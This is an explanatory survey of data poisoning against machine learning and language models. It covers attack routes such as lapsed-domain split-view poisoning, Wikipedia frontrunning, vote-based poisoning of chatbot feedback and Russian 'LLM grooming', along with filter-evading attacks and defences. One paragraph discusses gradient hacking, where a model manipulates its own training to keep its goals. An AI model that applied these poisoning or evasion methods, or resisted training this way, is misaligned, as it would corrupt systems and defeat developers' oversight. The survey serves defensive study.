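Finding a good score function is much harder for real models. Bose and colleagues found them for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, with poison rates from 1% to 5%. Three attacks, two of which used the model's current weights, always did less damage than the certified limit. The worst possible attack would do an amount of damage between what they observed and that limit. Bose and colleagues also used the certificates to choose training settings that made the models less vulnerable.

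Bose and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Their model was linear and rated answers for helpfulness or correctness, using features from a ready-made language model. This is closer to how developers train assistants, but the certificate covered only the linear part, and they leave deep networks to future work. They also assume that poison arrives at random times. An attacker who can choose the moment, as Wang and Chaudhuri's could, might do more damage than the certificate allows.

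*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies models trained by gradient descent against an attacker who knows the architecture, starting weights, data and training settings. This is a strong assumption even if the attacker doesn't respond during training. An attacker who also knew the order of the batches could simulate the whole run beforehand and would learn nothing new by watching it.

### Another meaning of "adaptive"

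Statisticians call an attacker "adaptive" if they see the clean data before deciding how to corrupt it, and "oblivious" if they have to decide before anyone collects the data. Neither watches a model train, so a static poisoner who has read the training set would count as adaptive in this sense.

An attacker can gain a lot by seeing the data. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many different values a random source can produce, when all of them are equally likely. The fewer values the source has, the more often they repeat in a sample. With a million possible values, a sample of 3,000 contains about four or five repeated pairs. An adaptive attacker, who sees the sample, can remove one value from each pair, which makes the source appear to have far more values than it does. An oblivious attacker doesn't know which values will repeat. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical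 adversaries are equivalent*, prove that for a source with up to m values, about √m examples are enough against an oblivious attacker who removes data, but about m are needed against an adaptive one.

More data can make up for this disadvantage. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the two kinds of attacker are equivalent in general, but proved it only in special cases, such as attackers who can only add examples. Blanc and Valiant proved it for a much wider range of attackers. They collect a larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random part of it, so an attacker who has seen the whole sample still doesn't know which part the algorithm will use.

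The larger sample may have to be enormous. If the algorithm needs n examples, the theorem guarantees success with a number proportional to

n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴

where d is the number of ways in which the attacker can change an example and ε is now the permitted difference between the results. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples, n⁴ alone is a trillion. Much less may be enough in practice, but some increase is unavoidable. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, studied the problem of testing whether the mean of bell-shaped data is zero. In some cases, the number of examples needed rises from n to about n^(4/3), or from 1,000 to roughly 10,000 if constants are ignored. They also found strong evidence that the gap disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

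The equivalence can fail when the data can take infinitely many values. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) describes a learning task that is possible when an oblivious attacker adds examples but impossible when an adaptive one does. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because the sample size their result requires grows with the number of possible changes.

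Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset secret gives little extra protection. Suciu and colleagues tested one particular attack on a malware detector with a fixed training set, and it succeeded much less often when the attacker had only a tenth of the training data. This does not necessarily contradict Blanc and Valiant's theorem, which concerns the best possible attack and applies when the defender can collect more data.

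### Who could respond during training?

Most people who contribute data can't watch a training run, but they may be able to respond between rounds if the model is updated often on user feedback. An insider with access to a partly trained model is a more serious concern, because they could tailor poisoned examples to its current state.

Some AI safety researchers have also discussed gradient hacking, the hypothesis that a model with its own goals might behave in ways that lead training to preserve those goals. Unlike a human poisoner, who chooses data from outside the process, the model would have to work through the same weights that training is changing. This is one reason to doubt the hypothesis, since gradient descent would tend to weaken any part of the model that raised the loss. The model would also need detailed knowledge of how its behaviour affects its updates. Gradient hacking is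 more plausible in reinforcement learning, where a model's own actions produce the data it learns from, but successful poisoning by people is not evidence that a model could do it.

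## Which settings let an attacker get poison into training data?

Most research on poisoning assumes that an attacker can already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) cite dozens of papers that make this assumption and ask whether anyone could do it in practice. That depends on who can write to the data, what they can find out about the victim model, whether anyone checks the labels, and how long the poison has to keep working.

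| Setting | Who can write to the data | What they can know | Who checks the labels | How long the poison must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scale scraping | Anyone with a page that the developer collects | Sometimes the list of pages, rarely the model | Usually nobody | Through pretraining and all later training |
| Public fine-tuning sets | Anyone whose contribution the maintainer accepts | The other examples, and often the starting model | The maintainer, to varying degrees | As long as developers use that version |
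| Hired contributors | The people paid to write or label examples | The task and its instructions | Supervisors, often on a sample | One training run |
| Reused feature extractor | Whoever supplies the fine-tuning data | The extractor's exact weights | Depends on the fine-tuning data | Until the developer changes extractor |
| Malware classifiers | Anyone who can submit files | Some of the features | Outside antivirus tools | Until one malicious file gets through |
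| User feedback | Any user | The current model's answers | Often nobody | Until the next update, when the attacker can vote again |
| Insiders | Staff with access | Potentially everything | Possibly the insider | One training run |

Few attackers have both a way to get poison into training data and detailed knowledge of the model. Anyone can put up a web page, but its owner knows little about the models that will train on it. The people who may know everything about a model are employees of the company that trains it, and there are only so many of them.

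### Links that change hands

A dataset of several hundred million pictures is usually too large, or legally too awkward, to hand out as files. The maintainer instead publishes a list of links with a caption for each, and every developer downloads the pictures separately. The picture behind a link may change before a developer downloads it. If a website's owner lets its registration lapse, an attacker can buy the address and put different pictures there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different pictures at the same address.

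In 2022, researchers checked ten image datasets made up of web links, and they later added three more. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed web addresses to control roughly 0.01% to 0.8% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their addresses had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of it for $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links and some addresses had lapsed by then.

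To find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domain names from each and logged the requests. They served no pictures, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The buyer of an address can't change the captions, which are in the published list, so this attack is harder than one in which the attacker chooses both picture and caption. Carlini and colleagues tested whether it still works on their own copy of LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pictures. They looked for affordable addresses whose captions already suited the attack, replaced 1,000 pictures and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified a chosen picture in the way the attack intended. A second attack, which made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as unsafe, worked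 more than 90% of the time.

A thousand pictures is 0.00025% of that dataset. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 pictures, though few would have had useful captions.

To see whether someone had already done this, the researchers also searched for addresses that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M. An older dataset had one, owned by a speculator who showed advertisements in place of every picture.

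### Edits that outlive their correction

Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and each copy preserves any false edits that are on a page when it is copied. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who can predict when a page will be copied can edit it just beforehand, leaving little time for anyone to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

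"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated, from the record of past edits and reversions and without making any new edits, that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5% of English articles in a copy of Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. The researchers don't expect anyone to reach such figures, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' accounts and addresses. But an attacker might need to poison only a few articles, and could try repeatedly.

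### Partial fixes

Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. Developers then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers wrote a hash-checking option for the most popular download program. Three datasets that other groups released later had no hashes.

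Hashes stop the attack completely, but they also reject many harmless pictures. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the rest, so a developer who required a match would throw away over 60% of the surviving pictures to keep out a few bad ones. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes wouldn't help much, since an attacker can design a picture to match it.

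For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back until trusted editors finish their corrections. By their figures, editors revert about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would remove four-fifths of what now gets through. A delay would help less with rarely visited articles and with languages that have few editors.

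Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, the main source of text for large language models, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and nobody is responsible for correcting it. An attacker can publish a few hundred poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but can't know which pages a developer will collect or which will pass its filters.

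### Small datasets and the people who write them

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than web crawls, and developers often download them from public repositories. A contributor can usually read all the examples and may be able to guess which models developers will train on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies of poisoned preference data mostly gave the attacker control of both the question and the answer. This assumption is fair for a public dataset, because a contributor writes both. The main obstacle is a maintainer who reads the submissions, which is feasible with a thousand examples but much less so with a hundred thousand.

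Hired contributors have an easier way in, because the developer asks them for examples. One of the few reports of real poisoning comes from a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, which asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. One replied that employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, "harming the models". The report is a single anonymous sentence with no measurements, but the attack is plausible and needs no mathematics. The labellers controlled the labels, so they could do harm without a surrogate model or a specific input to target.

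### A public feature extractor

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark showed that attackers do far better when they know the victim's feature extractor. A developer who downloads a popular extractor therefore gives attackers a large advantage, because they can download the same one.

Fine-tuning models made by others is common. In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) questioned 271 practitioners. They found that 48.1% fine-tuned such models, and only 24.3% said they used no outside models. The 48.1% figure doesn't show how many froze the feature extractor, as the strongest attacks require, or how many used a model that an outsider could identify.

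An attacker who knows the extractor also needs a way to add examples to the training data. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its own scans, an outsider who knows every weight of that model still can't add a scan. The danger is greatest when the extractor is public and outsiders can contribute training data, for example when a small company trains a product classifier on pictures that its sellers upload.

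### Malware detectors

Makers of malware detectors constantly need new files, and many of these come from strangers. Outside antivirus tools often label the files. An attacker can therefore submit files freely but can't choose their labels, so the poison has to be clean-label.

Suciu and colleagues' attack on an Android malware detector was of this kind, and it worked far less often when the attacker didn't know all the features the detector used. A company can therefore protect itself by keeping some features secret, although the attacker needs to fool only one version of the detector.

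A reply in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey suggests how open this route can be. One family of malware had become so common among the incoming files that a newly trained detector did worse than its predecessor. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter and didn't consider it an attack. Still, files from strangers changed the model enough to affect its release, although nobody had designed them to do that.

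### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and developers use some of these votes in later training. Hillel and colleagues found that an attacker can use these votes to poison the training data, even though users can only reward answers the model has already produced. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the answer only when it is the false one.

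The random choice matters because a vote for an answer the model would always give can't make that answer more likely, so it hardly changes the weights, just as an example the model has already fitted hardly changes them. If the model almost never gives the answer, the attacker rarely gets a chance to vote for it. An answer that comes up about half the time avoids both problems. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two small open models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

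They then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of which were poison. Some of the poison described an invented animal as real, some contained false financial news, and some favoured code that skips a security check. After training, the researchers tested the model by asking it to pick one of two answers and by letting it answer freely.

| Subject of the poison | Poisoned answer when choosing between two | Poisoned answer when answering freely |
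|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | From 5% to 51%, or 65% when the attacker added the question to the prompt | Almost none |
| False financial news | From 34% to 80.7% | Almost none |
| Insecure code | Up to 53% | 60% |

The difference between the two tests matters because real users ask open questions. For the animal and the news, the model went back to its original answers even when 40% of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach, perhaps because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it more likely to do so.

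Success depended more on the number of poisoned votes than on their share. With 100 poisoned examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. One determined person could cast a hundred votes, and probably a thousand. Most of the tests used KTO, which learns from individual votes. The effect was far weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. The reported figures for DPO were only 11% when the model was choosing and 5% when it answered freely.

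The attacker can also test the model after each update and vote again, the situation Bose and colleagues had in mind. Commercial developers don't disclose what they do with votes before training on them. A developer could remove most of this poison by ignoring votes on answers that the user had dictated.

### Insiders

Insiders are the only people who regularly have the full knowledge and control that white-box studies assume. An employee may be able to read the training data, download the partly trained model and approve changes to the labels.

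Companies may overlook insiders. When Grosse and colleagues asked in 2022 why poisoning might be irrelevant, the most common reason, given in 14 replies, was that nobody outside could reach the data. Others said their own staff curated it. Both are good reasons not to worry about strangers, but neither precaution would have stopped the resentful labellers.

### How laboratory assumptions compare with practice

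In a 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues tried to measure the gap between research and ordinary business, using a set of studies that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed. In 13 of 16 papers on lowering a model's accuracy, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker could alter more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 used 10–30% and 12 used less.

Only 6.6% of the 271 practitioners surveyed said that third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said they could not. To use a backdoor, an attacker must also be able to send inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of practitioners allowed both. Attackers would also rarely have white-box knowledge, since only 7.7% of practitioners made the model itself public.

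Indirect access through public data was more common. Even among respondents who kept their final training data closed, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources. Of all respondents, 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% used some but less than a tenth. At most 10.7% fell in the 10–30% range that researchers had studied most.

However, comparing these percentages makes attacks look easier than they are. If a company takes 20% of its data from the web, one attacker still can't write all of that 20%. Carlini and colleagues' attacker, with $1,000 to spend, controlled well under 1% of a dataset made entirely of web links. An attack that needs 10% of the data is therefore unrealistic for nearly everyone in the survey. Dirty-label backdoors that need only a few dozen pictures are much more realistic.

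The respondents were volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, and the researchers excluded people who only worked with services like ChatGPT. The results describe companies that build their own models, often small ones. They are weak evidence about the developers of large language models, who depend far more on public text.

Reports of actual attacks were rare. In the 2022 survey, 17.3% of the 139 respondents said that someone had circumvented one of their systems, but most of the incidents they described were ordinary break-ins or too vague to classify. Two were poisoning incidents, the sabotaged labels and a briefly mentioned case in which someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. Poisoning is hard to notice, so the true number may be higher.

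### The campaign to poison AI

Some people now encourage others to poison training data as a protest. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, they hope to make future models so unreliable that companies stop scraping other people's work. Some want to flood the web with misleading text, while artists use tools such as Nightshade, whose effect fades as developers adapt. SoylentNews' *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* reproduces an essay that compares data poisoning to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls, and suggests that anyone can take part by inventing facts on a website, joking on Reddit or editing Wikipedia.

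Neither account includes a commercial model that changed as a result. The essay relies on the finding that 250 documents can be enough, but those documents all taught one response to one trigger. If a thousand protesters each invent a different falsehood, their contributions resemble random noise, which large models tolerate well. A coordinated group that repeated one false claim about an obscure subject would have a better chance.

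TechRadar points out that poisoning done in protest may pose the greatest risk to organizations the protesters aren't targeting, such as hospitals and banks. These organizations often train models on narrower datasets with fewer checks, so poison that a large developer filters out could still harm a smaller one.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the case that people most often describe as real poisoning. This group of websites republishes Russian state propaganda in dozens of languages, and it produced 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for human readers that in February 2025 it proposed that the network was mass-producing text to influence language models. It called this "LLM grooming".

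PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, soon tested ten chatbots. They repeated false claims from the network in more than 33% of cases, and seven of them cited its articles as sources. A chatbot that links to an article has almost certainly just found it by searching, as with the hot dog championship, so the audit mainly shows that the network had got into search results.

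Later studies support this reading:

- In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index reports tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news had hardly covered. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI's explanation is that the models search for information and find only those sites.
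- The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation that is separate from the Pravda network. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. Demos describes the method as poisoning of retrieval.
- The German broadcaster NDR studied the network's German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years. Chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, as Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports.

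These rates differ so much because the tests used different questions. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little other coverage, so its 70% is not the rate an ordinary user would see. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies survey results, search trends and assumptions about how people use chatbots, so an error in any of them would carry through to the total. The estimate also counts these answers whatever their cause, without separating training from search.

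Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, UK and EU sanctions, are better evidence of intent. They included imitations of Wikipedia, false think tanks and reference sites built specifically for developers to scrape into training data, according to a Bloomberg report that Lautman summarises in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*. One operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly targets for influencing AI systems. The plans don't show that any model changed, and the agency, as a contractor, had reasons to promise its client a lot.

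Lautman also describes a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all drew maps that showed Crimea as Russian. The engineer who ran the test attributed this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that many programs use, which lists Crimea under Russia. This may be a real effect of training data, but it is a doubtful example of poisoning. Natural Earth's policy is to show who controls a territory in practice, which is enough to explain the label without sabotage.

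None of these studies shows that the Pravda network changed a trained model. To show that, researchers would have to turn off a model's search and find that it still repeats claims that appear almost nowhere outside the network, or compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the network's pages. Such an effect is still possible, because the network has published far more text than any poisoning experiment used, and little other text contradicts it on obscure subjects. But the sites are now well known, and developers can exclude them by name.

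### Guidance and law

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and US and foreign partner agencies published a non-binding information sheet on data security for AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, the sheet treats data as part of the supply chain at every stage of an AI system's life. The agencies advise organisations to record where their data came from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and control who can alter it. They also discuss split-view and frontrunning poisoning.

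The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on data poisoning only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 15(5) requires these systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter how they behave. Their makers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* adds that Article 10 requires makers to manage the origin and collection of their data.

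These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Even then, Article 15(5) would usually not cover a general chatbot that repeats propaganda from a search result, because the chatbot isn't high-risk and because nobody has altered its training data.

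The legal position of people who poison data is less clear. The essay reproduced on SoylentNews suggests they could face criminal penalties under US or UK computer misuse laws and would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. Intent and access seem likely to matter. An artist who alters a picture on her own website has a much stronger defence than someone who buys a lapsed web address to corrupt a dataset.

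## How well do defences against fixed poison work?

The most common defence is a filter that discards unusual-looking examples before training. The idea is that poison that does a lot of harm should look different from the clean data.

Suppose the developer of the classifier with two class means knows that the true mean of class A is −1, and discards every example labelled A that lies more than 1 away from it. This removes all six poisons at +3 and no clean examples. An attacker who knows the rule can place poison at 0, the edge of the allowed range, but needs 34 poisons to get the target input at 0.2 misclassified. No amount of poison within the allowed range can get the input at 0.8 misclassified, because the boundary can't reach 0.5.

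In practice, a developer usually has to estimate the mean from data that already contain the poison, which shifts the estimate towards the poison. If the attacker puts 21 poisons at 0.42, the estimated mean of class A is −0.58. The poisons are exactly 1 away from it, so the filter keeps them, and they move the boundary to 0.21. With 50 poisons at +1, the estimated mean is 0, and the filter discards every clean example below −1 but keeps all the poison.

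### What a filter can guarantee

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated the most damage that any poison could do after getting past a filter of this kind. Their limit holds for any choice of weights w:

trained model's average loss on clean data ≤ L̄(w) + ε · max ℓ(z, w)

L̄(w) is the average loss on the clean data with weights w, ε is the number of poisons per clean example, and the maximum is over every example z that the filter allows. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean data and poison together, so the trained model's total can't exceed the total for any w. Each poison can add no more to w's total than the worst example the filter allows. The researchers searched for the w that gives the lowest limit. They had to assume that the loss on new inputs is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that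 the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter.

They first tested a filter that used the true class means, which real developers don't know. With 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, they certified that a linear support vector machine would misclassify at most 7% of handwritten 1s and 7s, and at most 10% of pictures of dogs and fish. The best attacks they found reached an error rate of only 4%. Suya and colleagues raised the error rate on dogs and fish to 28% with fewer than 10 poisons per 100 clean examples when no filter was used.

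Film reviews were much harder to protect. Poison amounting to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filter had the true means. Reviews have a large number of features, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker has more room to build harmful examples that stay within the filter's limit.

When the filter had to estimate the means from poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the defence on the two picture tasks at poison levels up to 5%. At 30% poison, an attack raised the error rate on 1s and 7s to 40%.

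### Poison designed to get past the filter

A year later, the same three researchers tested a wider range of filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five, which discarded examples that:

- lay far from the mean of their class
- lay far from it along the line between the two class means
- had a high loss under a model trained on all the data
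- didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data
- lay far from their nearest neighbours

To fool a nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker puts the poisons close together, so that each one's nearest neighbours are other poisons. For filters based on class means, the attacker searches only among positions the filter allows. For the loss filter, the attacker picks a model that does badly on test inputs but fits the training data well, then chooses poison that this model also fits well. The poison then has a low loss once training has reached that model.

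Attacks designed to evade filters raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, using 3% poisoned data. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the defensive filters. Such a defence therefore stops attackers who haven't planned for it, and a developer who tests it only on old attacks will overestimate how well it works.

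These results are consistent with the trainer's advantage of moving second, because in these experiments the attacker moved second. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the developer's training method, including the filter, and had the clean data and the test inputs. Fawkes users, by contrast, had posted their photographs before the trainer chose a method. The outcome depends on whether the attacker knew about the filter when making the poison.

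In the toy example, 34 poisons at 0 get past a filter that allows a distance of 1 from the true mean. If the developer later tightens the limit to 0.5, the filter removes all 34 and keeps every clean example. The attacker can't respond by moving the poisons to −0.5. Similarly, a developer who learned of Koh and colleagues' method could start discarding tight clusters of near-identical examples.

This advantage has limits. An attacker can prepare for several well-known filters at once, as Koh and colleagues did. A developer trying new filters also needs to be able to tell when one has worked, which is difficult without knowing what the attack was meant to do.

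### Detection from a few confirmed poisons

Filters for deep networks usually look for outliers among the features the network computes. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that these filters also assume poison lies far from clean data, although attacks can be designed to place it close. Its own method, EPIC, instead drops examples during training if their gradients are unlike those of other examples.

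Filtering out suspected poison can remove a lot of clean data. When Han and colleagues tested the EPIC defence against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate to between 5% and 10%, but it discarded about 40% of the training images and caught fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Those it caught may have included the most effective ones.

Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, starts from examples that an expert has already checked. On CIFAR-10 it used 22 of these: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on a separate dataset measures how similar each remaining image is to the 22. The image's score is

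Σ_j e^(τ s_j) g_j / Σ_j e^(τ s_j)

where s_j is its similarity to checked image j, g_j is 1 if that image is poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE discards an image if the score is 0.5 or more, which means that the two poisons together outweigh the 20 clean images. Because it doesn't train anything on the 22 images, it can't overfit them.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE caught at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average against feature collision, the bullseye polytope and gradient matching. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE discarded 1.5–2% of the training set, and about a third to a half of the discarded images were clean. Models trained from scratch lost about 5 points of accuracy, but they also lost 4 to 7 points with every other defence in that test, including one that discarded only about 200 images. Something other than the missing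 data therefore probably caused the drop.

SAGE did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught only 126 of 250 poisons, although the bullseye polytope attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it lowered success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

SAGE also needs someone to find two poisons. At the 1% poison rate in the CIFAR-10 tests, a perfect inspector would have to examine about 200 random images to find them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of clean-label poisons, and an inspector with that miss rate would have to examine about 1,400. The clean examples must also cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to catch most of the rest, and it discarded 1,500–2,200 clean images instead of about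 200.

The researchers didn't test an attacker who designs poison to get past SAGE. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that finding two of them reveals less about the others, though each poison might then be less effective.

### Detection from clean examples alone

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, describe a backdoor detector that needs 30 clean examples of each class but no confirmed poisoned examples. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

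The developer first trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor and all, and uses it to compute features. For each training image, SCR finds the weighted average of the clean examples' features that comes closest to the image's own. It then subtracts this average:

r = h − Σ_j α_j h_j, where every α_j ≥ 0 and the α_j add up to 1

Here h is the features of the image, and h_j is the features of clean example j from the same class. The remainder r is the part of h that the clean examples don't account for. An unusual but clean image can also have a large remainder, so SCR looks for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction, as they would if the images shared a trigger. It then discards the images in that class whose remainders extend unusually far in that direction.

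The researchers tested SCR on backdoors that worked at least 80% of the time without a defence. This table gives averages over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets:

| Dataset | Poison caught by SCR | Clean images wrongly discarded | Poison caught by the best of eight other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 68.8% |
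| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.2% | 87.0% |

After the researchers retrained the model on the remaining images, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. The model's overall accuracy was within 0.3 points of what it reached when they removed all of the poison and nothing else.

SCR assumes that the attacker has chosen only one class, which it finds by comparing that class with the others. When Yang and colleagues left out this comparison, SCR wrongly discarded 47–63% of the clean images, so an attacker who planted backdoors in many classes might defeat it. On CIFAR-10, SCR discarded 2% of the clean images, but if they all came from the attacked class, that was about a fifth of the class's clean images. Detection got worse with very few clean examples.

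The other detectors' results are a reason to be cautious about SCR's. FLARE, a detector published in 2025, caught only 33–53% of the poison in these tests, depending on the dataset. A detector that does well on the attacks its designers chose can do badly on attacks chosen by another team. Most of the attacks used to test SCR were designed before it existed.

A defence with a high detection rate can also miss enough poison for some attacks to work. SAGE caught 480 of 500 poisons, leaving 20, which is too few for gradient matching. But the dirty-label attack in *Diversity Matters* planted a backdoor using the same dataset by altering only 20 images. None of SCR's tests used fewer than 50 poisons, so they don't show whether it would detect an attack that small.

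### Changing how the model trains

Developers can also leave the poison in the data and try to make the model less sensitive to it. Augmentation, such as randomly cropping and mirroring training images, can disrupt poison, but Geiping and colleagues largely overcame this by applying the same changes while crafting their poison. Like filters, augmentation protects much better against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

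Another defence is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The usual penalty on large weights limits how far a single example can move the model. However, Koh and colleagues found that strengthening it can make a linear classifier easier to attack. They attribute this to the model becoming less able to fit the few poisoned examples. Those examples probably then keep pulling on the weights.

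Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses a different penalty. It grows when small changes to an input have a large effect on the loss, as adding a trigger does:

L + (κ/2) ‖∇ₓL‖²

The gradient here is with respect to the input x instead of the weights, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Granziol studies this in kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example, and which he uses as a model of very wide neural networks. Suppose m nearly identical poisons have the attacker's label. They shift the model's output on an input with the trigger by about

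k₀ m / (c + m)

where k₀ is the similarity between that input and the poisons, and c depends on the ordinary penalty on the model. The shift grows in proportion to m at first, then levels off.

The analysis also shows how a backdoor can escape detectors that look for directions in which the model is unusually sensitive. For a given shift, the signal these detectors rely on is proportional to the squared distance between the triggered input and the poison. If the triggered input is ten times closer to the poison, the signal is 100 times weaker, but the backdoor works at least as well.

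Granziol proves that the new penalty weakens such poison but also makes the model fit its training data less well. In tests on deep networks, augmentation alone did not stop the attack, but the two together worked better. This table shows results with both, at a poison rate of 2%:

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
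|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The paper claims to have produced the first known neural networks "immune to data poisoning". It recommends longer training to recover the lost accuracy, but the table doesn't support this advice. With the strongest penalty, longer training raised accuracy by 4 points but also raised the attack success rate from 7% to 71%. These results were almost the same as those from the middle setting at 90 epochs, so the extra training mostly undid the stronger penalty's protection.

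### Training many models and letting them vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example added to the data falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

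Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a picture shows a stop sign. Each vote the attacker changes narrows the gap by two, so after 19 changes "stop sign" still wins 51 to 49. The attacker needs at least 20 poisons, each in a different part, to reach a tie. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), a tie goes to the lower-numbered class, so the 20th vote changes the answer only if that class is the attacker's.

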